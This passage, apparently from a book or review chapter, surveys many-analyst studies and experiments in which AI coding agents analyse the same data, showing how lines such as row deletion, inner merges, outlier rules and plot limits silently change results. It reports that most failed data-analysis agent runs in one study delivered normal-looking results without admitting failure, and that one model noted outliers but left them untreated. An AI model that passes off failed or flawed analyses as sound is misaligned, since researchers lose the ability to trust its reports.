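The two sociologists who disputed Borjas and Breznau's result also object more broadly to many-analyst studies. They argued earlier, about the football data, that the teams disagreed largely because nobody had told them exactly what to estimate.

An analyst could read "Are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" as a request to compare two averages, in which case they shouldn't adjust for a player's position. An analyst who reads it as a question about discrimination, meaning whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, has to adjust for position, since defenders get more red cards. The critics found both readings in the teams' reports. They also found teams that looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few that seem to have tried unusual methods because many other teams were analyzing the same data.

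To test the objection, they chose the question about discrimination and ran 486 specifications that they considered reasonable for it. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

That comparison makes the objection look stronger than it is, because much of the original spread comes from the two very imprecise estimates near 2.9. Without them, the standard deviation of the published estimates falls from 0.45 to about 0.18. Among the ten teams that the critics were sure had studied discrimination, it was 0.10. Analysts' estimates do seem to vary less when the question is clearer, but the reduction is smaller than in the headline numbers. The 486 specifications also started from one prepared dataset, so they could not include the differences that arise when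 separate people prepare the data or make coding mistakes. The critics acknowledge this limitation.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar complaint about the immigration study. The organisers supplied two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas as different as housing and pensions. Immigration could reduce support for one policy but not another, so some estimates that seem to disagree may be correct answers to different questions.

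The reply is that published research often starts from questions just as vague. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in the social sciences, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data they think are suitable for testing it. Critics of the football study agree that many articles define their quantity of interest poorly, but they expect the theory section and peer review to remove some of the ambiguity.

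Both sides can be right, because the objection is about the cause of the spread and the reply is about how common it is. If a vague question produces the spread, it will also do so in ordinary research, where usually only one team answers and nobody sees the alternatives. A researcher who asks a language model to "test whether immigration reduces support for social policy" has specified the estimand no more clearly than Breznau and colleagues did for their teams.

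### Four predictions for AI-written code

If AI-written analyses behave like human ones, these studies suggest four predictions. Researchers have begun to test some of them by giving AI analysts the same tasks.

1. Results will vary where instructions are vague. The spread should shrink when the request names the population, the outcome and the comparison. It should not disappear, since even the football teams that had read the question in the same way got somewhat different answers.

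2. Data preparation will matter most. Of the five decisions that Borjas and Breznau singled out, four concern which countries and survey years to include or how to build the variables, and only one concerns the statistical model. Huntington-Klein and colleagues tested the point more directly in 2025 by having economists repeat one task, first freely, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with data that the organisers had already cleaned. The estimates moved closer together only at the last step. "Most" is still a strong word, because the football teams started from a ready-made dataset and found plenty to disagree about.

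3. Many decisive choices will go unreported. Researchers can't report a choice that they didn't notice making, and the human teams made many of those while writing the code themselves. Someone who accepts a finished script has even less reason to notice that it drops a country or averages six survey questions into one score.

4. Readers of the final report will not see these choices. They get one estimate and a confidence interval that covers only sampling error. Even well-informed readers may not be able to compensate. The football teams rated the quality of one another's analyses, and the ratings did not account for the differences in results. The participants in Menkveld and colleagues' study underestimated the nonstandard errors even though they had analysed the data themselves.

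## How can a few accepted lines of code change a result?

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 500 people to a treatment and 500 to a control group, and the treatment has no effect on recovery. Half of each group recovers, and everyone who recovers comes to the follow-up visit. Of those who don't recover, 40% of the treated people miss the visit, perhaps because of side effects, but only 20% of the controls do. Outcomes are recorded only at this visit, so the data file has a blank for everyone who missed it.

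The researcher asks a coding assistant to compare recovery rates, and the script includes this line of Python:

`trial = trial.dropna()`

The line deletes every row that contains a blank.

| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 250 | 250 |
| Did not recover, came to the visit | 150 | 200 |
| Did not recover, stayed away | 100 | 50 |
| Rows left after the deletion | 400 | 450 |
| Recovery rate in those rows | 62.5% | 55.6% |

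The treatment now seems to raise the recovery rate by about 7 percentage points. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error, which it calculates from the recovery rate in both groups together (500 out of 850, or 58.8%):

z = (0.625 − 0.556) / √[0.588 × 0.412 × (1/400 + 1/450)] ≈ 2.05

This gives p ≈ 0.04, so the paper would report a significant benefit. If researchers repeated the trial many times, chance would shift the counts a little, and slightly more than half of the repetitions would give a significant result, although the test should have a false-positive rate of 5%. With 5,000 people per group and the same percentages, p would be less than one in a billion.

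Deleting incomplete rows is sometimes harmless. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) explains that it gives unbiased results if the values are missing entirely at random. It also wouldn't distort this comparison if, in each group, 30% of the people who didn't recover had stayed away. Both recovery rates would then be too high, at 58.8%, but the difference between them would be zero.

Counting everyone who stayed away as not recovered, instead of deleting them, gives 50% in both groups, which happens to be right. Counting them all as recovered gives 70% against 60%, which is further from the truth than the result of deleting them. Without any assumption about the 150 missing people, the data are compatible with anything from a harm of 10 percentage points to a benefit of 20. The researcher can't choose between these methods from the data file alone and needs to know why people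 stayed away.

The sentence "we analysed the 850 patients with complete data" would be true. A careful reader might notice that 20% of the treated patients are missing, compared with 10% of the controls, but only if the paper gives the group sizes.

### Merges, duplicates, outliers and standard errors

A script can drop the same 150 people without any line that mentions deletion. Suppose the trial keeps one file of everyone who enrolled and another of those who came to the visit, and the script merges the two on patient number. The default merge in pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, is an inner merge, which keeps only the patients found in both files. The result is again 62.5% against 55.6%.

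*Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) gives an example with two tables of three rows each, whose country columns have no values in common. An inner merge returns an empty table. A merge that keeps every row of the first table returns three rows, with the second table's values left blank. A merge that keeps every row of both tables returns six rows. None of these merges produces a warning, and the code would look the same if the countries had matched.

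Merges can also multiply records. If a patient number appears three times in one file and four times in the other, the merged table has twelve rows for that patient. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly geomagnetic measurements that had no header row. The code read the first line of data as column names, and the merge that followed made the table 260 times too long without an error message. An automatic check on the number of rows caught the problem.

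Removing duplicates can change which question an analysis answers. Suppose that, in another trial, 100 people in each group came to visits in weeks 4 and 12, and the script keeps one row per person. The usual command keeps whichever row comes first. By week 4, 60 of the treated people and 30 of the controls had recovered. By week 12, 80 people in each group had recovered. If the file is in date order, the script keeps the week 4 rows, and the treatment seems to double the recovery rate. If the newest rows come first, it keeps the week 12 rows, and the treatment seems to have no effect. Both results are correct, but the first is about how fast people recover and the second is about how many have recovered by week 12. An earlier line that sorts the table, perhaps only to make it easier to read, determines which result the paper reports.

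Outlier rules can remove the effect being studied. Suppose a treatment prevents a rare complication that keeps patients in hospital for 44 days instead of 4. Five of 100 controls and one of 100 treated patients have the complication, so the average stay is 6 days for controls and 4.4 for treated patients. A common rule removes values more than three standard deviations from the mean, which here means any stay longer than about 26 days. A script that applies this rule drops all six patients with the complication. The average stay is then 4 days in both groups, and the treatment appears to have no benefit.

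A line can also leave the estimate alone and still change the conclusion. Regression functions usually calculate standard errors as if all observations were independent. Suppose a trial assigns whole clinics to the treatment or the control condition, and patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinic has m patients and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the default standard error is too small by a factor of

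√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is √3.45, or about 1.86. An estimate that seems to be 2.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.01) is really about 1.35 (p ≈ 0.18). If the treatment does nothing, the default gives a significant result about 29% of the time.

### Lines that draw graphs

Plotting code can also delete data, even though it looks like the safest part of a script to accept unread because the analysis seems to be over. The documentation of ggplot2, a popular graphics package for R, describes two ways to show only part of a graph. Setting limits on the scale turns every value outside them into a missing value before the package fits a trend line. Setting limits on the coordinate system with `coord_cartesian` only zooms in and leaves the trend line unchanged. In the documentation's example, which graphs 32 cars by engine size and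 weight, scale limits remove 24 of the cars from the fit.

Suppose x runs from 1 to 5 and y is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16. A straight line fitted to all five points has a slope of 3. The researcher then asks for a y-axis from 0 to 10. If the assistant sets the limits on the scale, the package drops the fifth point before fitting the line, and the slope falls to 1. If the assistant zooms in to that range instead, the slope stays at 3 and the line runs off the top of the graph. The package prints a warning when it removes rows, but only in the console, which the researcher may never see if an agent runs the code.

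The width of the bars in a histogram can hide or reveal a pattern. Suppose ten patients waited between 11 and 14 minutes and another ten between 26 and 29. Bars 10 minutes wide show two equal blocks side by side, as if waits were spread evenly from 10 to 30 minutes. With bars 5 minutes wide, the same data form two groups with nobody in between.

Few users knowingly choose the method ggplot2 uses to smooth data. By default, it draws a curve from many small local regressions when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, and it uses a different kind of model for larger datasets. A filter that reduces a dataset from 1,005 rows to 995 therefore also changes the method used to draw the curve.

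Error bars can show several different quantities. Suppose two groups of 100 people have average scores of 50 and 53, each with a standard deviation of 10. Bars that show the standard deviation extend 10 points each way and overlap almost completely. Bars that show the standard error extend 1 point and don't touch. Bars that show a 95% confidence interval extend about 2 points and overlap slightly, even though the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.03). Readers can't interpret the bars without knowing which quantity the code plotted. bioCEED's *Regression and ggplot*, a university teaching page, explains that the grey band the package draws around a trend line is a 95% confidence interval by default. The band shows uncertainty about the line, so many individual points can lie outside it, and it is calculated without any points that the axis limits removed.

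Graphs also influence what researchers test. Pu and Kay (2018) argue in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* that interactive charts may make forking paths worse, because a user can slice a dataset in hundreds of ways within seconds and remember only the view that looked interesting. They cite an experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues in which people explored artificial datasets, so the experimenters knew which patterns were real. On average, about 74% of the patterns participants reported were false.

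The visualisation researchers Jessica Hullman and Jeffrey Heer have objected that looking at charts isn't necessarily testing, because an analyst may just be getting to know the data. Pu and Kay accept that some uses are harmless. For example, a person who filters houses to find one to buy isn't drawing conclusions about houses in general. But they think that when someone does draw a general conclusion from a chart, the chart and its user together deserve the same scrutiny as a statistical model, which nobody would publish if it plainly fitted noise.

 

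When an agent draws dozens of charts and saves only one, the researcher has even less information for judging the result, because they never see the others.

### Errors and defensible choices

Some of these lines are mistakes, and others are choices that a competent analyst could defend. A reader often can't tell which from the code alone, because whether a line is a mistake depends on the study.

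| Line of code | Defensible if | A plain error if |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incomplete rows | The blanks have nothing to do with the outcome | The plan was to count everyone in the trial |
| Inner merge | The question is only about people in both files | One file has "007" where the other has "7" |
| Keep the first duplicate | The study is about first visits and the file is in date order | The file is in no particular order |
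| Remove extreme values | The values are impossible, such as an age of 430 | The values are real and the study is about total cost |
| Default standard errors | The observations are independent | The study assigned whole clinics |
| Limits on a graph's scale | The caption limits the trend to that range | The caption describes the trend in all the data |

A defensible choice can still give a wrong answer. In the trial, a researcher with no reason to suspect uneven dropout could have defended the deletion.

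Keane (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, compared Claude's analyses of eye-disease data with a published study of 7,802 eyes. Given only a general objective, all six runs in two of the three versions of Claude analysed 5,794 eyes for the main outcome, 184 fewer than the published study, because their code used a strict inequality, which leaves out values exactly at the limit. Keane classes this as an error, but the instructions hadn't specified the limit. With a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs matched the published number. The missing eyes made almost no difference to the median time to good vision, which was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run.

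Other lines in the same study were plainly wrong. The detailed plan said to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but several scripts included it. In the published analysis, patients who could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at 1.43 times the rate of others. In three of the runs that included injections, the figure was between 1.22 and 1.26. Another script split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This mistake made the model look better by raising its concordance, a measure of how often it ranks pairs of patients correctly, from 0.749 to 0.867.

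Even the published script's main model didn't account for some eyes belonging to the same patient. Claude's scripts had the same flaw, so comparing their results with the published numbers could not have revealed it.

Plain errors of this kind can be hard to spot in the output. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of these failed runs, about 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking result without reporting a failure. In one example, an inner merge ran successfully but lost a whole year of data.

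But models don't always make such errors. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well models that researchers can run on their own computers prepare data from a long-running study. The weakest model coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the error. The best model's data gave exactly the right coefficients in all six test regressions.

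Results still vary after analyses with detected errors are removed. Bertran and colleagues had a language model audit 4,946 AI-written analyses, of which 3,303 passed. One question was whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. Estimates from the analyses that passed still ranged from negative to positive. These analyses differed in the number of adjustment variables, the type of regression, the standard errors and how they combined survey years. Some errors probably got through because the auditor was also a language model.

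### One analysis, 480 attempts

Constructed examples show how a line of code can change a result, but not how often models write different lines. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave the same task to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They made the request either all at once or in five steps, and used four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

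The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, from 2013 to 2024. The models had to combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation in each year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a graph. The instructions resembled what a manager might tell a junior analyst, so they left some details open.

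Some attempts failed visibly. When Gemini Flash 3 received the task in steps, every run stopped at the second step because of a wrong file path. When scripts did run, they nearly always produced files with the right columns and plausible values. But the numbers often differed from a human analyst's, most of all in the second and third steps, where the scripts identified and counted reappointments.

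Sorting was one cause. The instructions were to mark a record as a reappointment if the same person had already appeared in the same post. Suppose someone has two records for a post in one year, and the original data mark only one as a reappointment. The script counts one reappointment if the unmarked record comes first, but two if the marked record does.

The scripts also handled missing values differently. About 1.5% of the records (56) have no organisation name. Some scripts dropped these records, and others treated the blank as a separate organisation. Treating it as an organisation can add as many as twelve points, one per year, to a regression that has only about 200. Some scripts also left out whole files or read the years differently.

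These differences affected the regression. The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, and they fell into clusters, which suggests that the scripts analyzed the data in a few distinct ways. Most of the estimates were far from significant, like the human analyst's, but a few from the all-at-once version could have led a researcher to report a significant relationship. Results could differ between runs of the same model with the same request, even at a temperature of zero.

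The models wrote these scripts without seeing any results, so p-hacking can't explain the variation. The pattern also fits the prediction from human studies that data preparation matters most. However, the evidence comes from one task and one dataset, and Cui and Alexander don't claim that every departure from the human analysis was wrong. An agent that could inspect its output might have corrected some of the problems.

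The experiment provides no evidence about the content of graphs, because for the last step the researchers checked only that an image file existed. A graph with the wrong axis limits or with a trend line fitted to a third of the data would have passed.

### Decisions missing from the written report

A reader who has only the paper depends on its description of the code. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) measured how much such descriptions leave out. They used 204 football-data analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for Bertran and colleagues, and scripts from 19 of the original human teams.

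Their method finds silent decisions by elimination. A language model first assigns every line of each script to an analytic decision or to a category such as loading, plotting or comments. It then divides the written report into claims and links each decision in the code to any claim that refers to it. A decision with no link is silent. The method doesn't need a predefined list of decisions, which matters because such lists are incomplete. About a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues had extracted from these analyses didn't fit any category on their own list.

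The scripts contained 3,946 decisions, or nearly 18 per analysis. Between 7% and 9% of these decisions were silent, or about one or two per analysis.

A second measure, recall, looks much worse. Recall is the share of decisions in the code that can also be recovered from the prose alone. It was about 0.64 for the AI reports and 0.53 for the human ones.

The two measures can differ this much because a vague sentence may be enough to link to a decision but not to recover it. Suppose the trial report includes the sentence "we analysed patients with complete data". A reader with the code can link this sentence to the line that deletes rows, so the decision isn't silent. Without the code, the reader can't tell whether the script deleted only people with no recorded outcome or also those with a blank in an irrelevant column, such as a phone number. Recall is therefore the more relevant figure for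 readers who don't have the code.

Even when a report mentions a decision, it may describe it wrongly. The description matched the code in about 92% of cases for the AI reports and 85% for the human ones.

AI reports may not be more complete in general. The agents were instructed to document every methodological choice, including exclusions and missing data, and an ordinary request may not include that instruction. There were also only 19 human scripts, and Balaji and colleagues don't consider the data good enough for a clean comparison of humans and AI.

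The silent share is also uncertain. It roughly doubled when the researchers used a different language model to read the same material, and they haven't established which reading is closer to the truth. It also leaves out axis limits, bin widths and error bars, because the method doesn't count plotting as a decision.

A report can easily omit some of the decisions that mattered most. Balaji and colleagues estimated how much each decision helped to predict whether an AI analysis would support the hypothesis. The method for calculating standard errors ranked first by a wide margin, and the treatment of players with no skin-tone rating was also in the top three. These are associations, since nobody assigned the choices at random and some tend to occur together. But the importance of standard errors makes sense in this dataset, because the same player appears with many different referees, which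 makes the default assumption of independence doubtful.

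## What do language models choose when instructions leave it open?

Trading volume can mean the number of shares that change hands or the total price paid for them. Suppose investors trade 100 shares of a fund at $200 each on a typical day, and ten years later they trade 80 shares at $400 each. Share volume has fallen by 20%, but dollar volume has risen by 60%, from $20,000 to $32,000. A researcher who asks whether trading volume grew could get a correct answer of yes or no, depending on the measure used.

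Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, studied this question with 150 coding agents. They modelled the experiment on the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues, replacing its 164 human teams with copies of Claude Code, 100 running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 running the more expensive Opus 4.6. Each agent received six questions about how trading had changed in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, along with every trade and price quote for the fund from 2015 to 2024. Agents running the same model had identical instructions and data, so they could differ only because of the randomness in how a model generates text.

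The question about volume was, in full, "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Estimates within each group were close, with the middle half spanning 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation among all 150 estimates.

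The agents disagreed much less where the instructions defined the quantity to be measured. Another question was about the quoted spread, which the instructions defined as the difference between the lowest price at which someone offers to sell and the highest price at which someone offers to buy. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, typically by 6.2% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the remaining variation came from whether an agent analysed the spread itself or its logarithm.

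These findings support the prediction that results will vary where instructions are vague. The prediction that data preparation will matter most holds only if preparation includes building variables, such as choosing between dollars and shares. Filtering mattered much less, largely because nearly all the agents did the same thing. Every agent kept only regular trading hours, and 85% did nothing about outliers.

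### The habits of different models

Another question was whether the market for the fund had become more efficient. In an efficient market, past price changes don't help to predict the next one. One way to check is the autocorrelation ρ, which measures how strongly each price change is related to the one before it and should be zero. Another is the variance ratio:

VR(q) = variance of price changes over q periods / (q × variance of price changes over one period)

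If successive changes are unrelated, their variances add up and the ratio is 1. The two measures are closely related, since VR(2) equals 1 + ρ, but a ratio over more periods also reflects patterns that take longer to appear.

Most Sonnet agents (87%) chose autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents chose variance ratios. For the quoted spread, 90% of Sonnet agents used raw values and 86% of Opus agents used logarithms. For volume, Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, while 80% of Opus agents chose dollars. A researcher who switches from one model to the other may therefore get a different analysis from the same request.

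Agents that chose the same measure could still estimate trends with opposite signs, because some took the absolute value of the autocorrelation and others kept the sign. If ρ goes from −0.02 to −0.04, the signed value falls and the absolute value rises, and the market has moved further from the ideal of zero autocorrelation. The typical estimate was +1.6% a year among agents that used absolute values and −0.6% among those that used signed values. A reader told only that autocorrelation fell can't tell whether the market became more efficient.

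*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a larger study by the same researchers, Gao and Xiao, treats the experiment with 150 agents as a pilot and adds 35 agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares. Someone who had used only Codex would have seen almost unanimous agreement that volume had fallen, without learning that most Claude agents had found growth. Running one model many times mainly tests how consistent its habits are. If many scientists rely on the same model, its habits could also shape a whole literature. For the spread, which the instructions had defined, Codex and Claude agents arrived at the same typical figure.

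All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight line to the measure, or to its logarithm, over time and reporting the slope. Among Menkveld and colleagues' human teams, 35% used a linear trend, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. The instructions, which specified an average change per year and included an example with a standard error, may be partly responsible. Gao and Xiao now acknowledge that this wording favours a trend. But the human teams had very similar instructions, and most of them didn't use a linear trend.

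### Reviewers and model papers

In Gao and Xiao's study, review by other AI agents left the agents' estimates as spread out as before. Two AI reviewers sent written comments to each agent, which could then revise its analysis. About 42% of the agents changed a measure, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. These changes didn't reduce the disagreement because each agent received different criticisms and the revisions moved the estimates in different directions.

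Next, every agent received the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest. This had a much larger effect. One of the six questions was about price impact, meaning how far a trade moves the price, and four of the five reports measured it the same way. The share of agents using that measure rose from 56% to 99%, and the spread of the estimates shrank by 80%.

The model papers disagreed on how to measure volume. Two counted shares, two measured dollars and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had measured dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had counted shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure, and the estimates were exactly as spread out as before. It is hard to see this as learning, because a good reason to measure dollars still holds after an agent reads a paper that counts shares.

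Exemplar papers could even increase disagreement among agents. On market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, but some measured the signed distance from 1 and others the absolute distance. The spread of the estimates more than doubled.

When agents converge after seeing each other's work, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The convergence may also reflect the preferences of the AI reviewers that determined which papers the agents saw. Similarly, if researchers give an agent a published paper to follow, the agent may adopt the paper's measure whether or not it suits the question.

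### Code written without seeing the data

*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with people on the task that the 164 human teams had done. The data were 720 million trade records for futures on a European share index. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from sharing the data with an AI company, so the model received only the instructions, a description of the variables and a few sample rows. It wrote a script, which the researchers ran on their own computers. The model then received error messages and warnings about missing or suspicious values, but no finished estimates, so it made its choices almost entirely without information about the results.

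The table shows how 158 such runs compared with the human teams on the question about market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or capped outliers | 34% | None |
| Removed the start and end of the trading day | 24% | None |
| Excluded certain days | 16% | One run |
| Analysed daily values | 32% | 1% |
| Fitted a linear trend | 36% | All |
| Averaged relative changes | 58% | None |

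The runs followed far fewer paths than the human teams did. Huang and colleagues conclude that this made the AI estimates less spread out, but their figures for the reported estimates are mixed. The middle half of the AI estimates was narrower than that of the human estimates on three of the six questions, equally wide on one and wider on two. The difference is clearer in the middle 80% of estimates, which was narrower for the AI runs on five questions. So GPT-5.2 produced few estimates as extreme as those some human teams reported.

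The exception was a question about how often clients' trades came from market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. A tenth of the AI estimates showed this share growing by 120% a year or more, while 90% of the human estimates were at or below 1%. One possible cause is that the data start before November 2009, but the field identifying these orders only exists from that date, as the instructions mentioned. A script that assumes there were no market orders before then would run without an error and find a very large increase.

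A narrow set of choices isn't always worse. Averaging relative changes can give very wrong results when data are noisy. If a measure halves one day and doubles the next, it ends where it started, but the average of −50% and +100% is +25%. Menkveld and colleagues traced many of the extreme human estimates to this method, so in this case the model's usual choice avoided a bias. The "errors" in the title are only departures from human practice, and Huang and colleagues don't say which is right.

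How much a choice matters depends on the question. When estimating clients' share of total trading volume, about half of the AI runs measured volume in euros and half in number of contracts. Nearly the same choice divided the Claude agents on SPY, but here it made no difference to the typical estimate, because the price appears in both the numerator and the denominator and mostly cancels out.

Some choices change between model versions. Huang and colleagues also ran three older OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. On the efficiency question, 169 of the 462 runs of these older models (about 37%) averaged relative changes, while none of the GPT-5.2 runs did. None of the 620 runs, old or new, did anything about outliers.

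Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so exact preferences, such as Sonnet 4.6's for autocorrelation, are mostly of historical interest. The tendency to leave outliers alone seems more likely to last, since it appears in four OpenAI models and, less strongly, in Claude agents that could inspect the data. The disagreement about volume will probably persist too, because the question is ambiguous. If a future model always chose dollars, the ambiguity would remain but be harder to notice.

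### Are agents less varied than people?

Both finance experiments suggest that agents use a narrower range of methods than people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the same question Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each did the task 20 times, and the researchers compared these runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams.

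The human teams ran 342 statistical models in total, Codex ran 359, and Claude Code ran 1,058 (about 53 per attempt). None of the agents' models matched any human model on all 174 decisions the researchers recorded. The researchers conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse.

| | Gao and Xiao | Huang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
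|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Six questions about trading in a US fund | Six questions about trading in European futures | One question about immigration and social policy |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Did the model see the data? | Yes | A few sample rows | Yes |
| What the researchers counted | One result per question | One result per question | Every model that an agent ran |
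| Variety compared with people | Narrower | Narrower | Similar or greater |

The tasks encouraged different amounts of variety. GPT-5.2 had to write a script that returned exactly one estimate for each question, so it could not report alternatives. The agents in the immigration study wrote a research plan and a table of all their models. Their data included six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration, so an agent could produce a dozen models just by trying every pair. Every agent's plan covered at least a dozen combinations, compared with 40% of the human teams' plans.

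Access to the data could also matter, since models may be less likely to remove extreme values when they write code without seeing the data. But this can't be the main explanation, because the Claude agents in the finance experiment had all the data and still fitted a linear trend every time.

The way of counting probably explains more. Suppose ten agents each run the same ten models and all report the same one as their main result. Counting every model gives ten methods, while counting only main results gives one. Both counts are legitimate. The first shows how much of the range of possible analyses an agent explores, and the second shows whether a reader would have got a different answer from a different agent.

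Even within the immigration study, the comparison depends on the measure. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of decisions the models share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one model uses decisions A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Two Codex models typically scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two human models, so by this measure Codex was clearly more uniform than the human teams. Claude Code also scored about 0.45, but some of that variety lies within single runs, in which an agent tried one alternative after another.

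On some important choices, both agents varied less than the human teams. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from an earlier published study, as did 30% of the Codex runs and 25% of the human teams. Only 10% of the Claude Code runs and 5% of the Codex runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. The choice of countries was one of the decisions that separated high from low estimates in the human study.

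Claude Code's main model usually included both the share of immigrants in the population and the number arriving each year. Codex normally entered them one at a time, as did the human teams. None of the teams' 342 models used both as main variables. When a model includes both, the estimate for arrivals compares countries and years that have the same share of immigrants, which is a different estimand from the effect of arrivals overall.

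More models did not lead to more varied answers. About 77% of Claude Code's estimates were not significant, compared with 59% of the human ones, and only 4% were significantly positive, compared with 19%. (What the agents concluded from such estimates is another matter, and proved easier to influence.)

No experiment has yet varied the task, the access to data and the counting method one at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. The narrower count is the relevant one for a researcher who accepts one main result from one agent, and it gives little reason to expect the variety that many human teams would provide.

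### Choices missing from a methods section

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether agents could recover choices that other researchers had made. The target was a 2014 study of immigration and social policy by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, with 72 published coefficients. The agents received increasing amounts of information, from the research question alone to the study's full materials. An exact match required the same significance level, and the same odds ratio and test statistic to three decimal places.

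Without the original code, Claude Code averaged less than 1% exact matches, whatever other information it had. Codex reached about 1% with the description of the methods and 39% when it also had the published results, which an agent can use to check its guesses. With the code, both agents reproduced everything except one misprint in the original tables.

The agents came much closer on the broad findings. Given only the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex did so for 78%.

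When the researchers looked into the mismatches, they found four choices about the data that neither the article nor its supplement described:

- what to do with the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the 1996 income question
- whether to count people outside the labour force as self-employed
- how to sort each survey's education codes into three levels
- which country to use as the baseline for comparing the others

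The income code shows how much such a detail can matter. Suppose 99 people earn $30,000 on average and one person declined to answer, which the survey records as 999,996. A script that treats that code as an income puts the average at about $39,700. A script could also drop the person or fill in a typical income, and a reader who sees only "we controlled for income" in the methods section can't tell which of the three was done. Even though the researchers had given the agents extra guidance on which survey columns and codes to use, the agents handled the four gaps differently from run to run, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 per outcome.

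Supplying the code answers every open question at once, including which statistical routine to use and how to round, so the experiment can't isolate how much each gap contributed. Brady and Finnigan's archived script answered all four questions. If an agent makes such choices and nobody keeps its script, the choices may be impossible to recover.

### Choices that are wrong by an answer key

Hardly any of the choices so far have been plainly wrong, and most of the experiments had no correct answer to compare them with. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that has correct answers. The test, P-Bench, consists of 425 tasks based on published studies in economics and biology and on medical data used for teaching. Each task gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset but doesn't name a statistical method. The agent has to choose a method, run it, and report a p-value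 and whether the result is significant at 0.05. The researchers compare its answers with a hidden key, which comes from running the reference analysis and has been checked by experts.

A task counts as hard if the reference method needs careful specification or if the researchers added problems to the data, such as extreme values. When an agent made the right decision, the researchers also checked whether its p-value was within half a standard error of the one in the key. If the key's p-value is 0.04, for example, anything from about 0.011 to 0.05 passes.

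| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, easy tasks | 93% | 71% |
| Right decision, hard tasks | 58% | 47% |
| Right decision and close p-value, easy tasks | 65% | 54% |
| Right decision and close p-value, hard tasks | 31% | 26% |

Tossing a coin would give the right decision half the time, so 58% is a poor score. DeepSeek scored 47% partly because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. On the hard tasks, nearly half of GPT-5.4's right decisions came with a p-value far from the one in the key, which suggests that it often reached the expected conclusion through a different analysis. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, and newer models would probably score higher.

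One task was to test whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity, the share of a sample that consists of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values in the data but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a highly significant relationship that depended on those few points. The relationship was not significant in a rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values by replacing each value with its position in the order.

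This failure is more worrying than overlooking the outliers, because a researcher who skimmed the agent's output would have seen a comment about extreme values and might have assumed that the analysis dealt with them.

An answer can differ from the key without being wrong, since, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge, several methods may be defensible for the same task. In one task about deaths among seriously ill patients, the reference analysis uses 5,732 of 9,105 patients after filtering and handling missing data. An agent that filled in missing values and kept more patients could get a different p-value and lose the point, although many statisticians would prefer its approach. The scores therefore mix errors with reasonable disagreement, and the share of right decisions is probably a better guide to plain errors than the stricter score.

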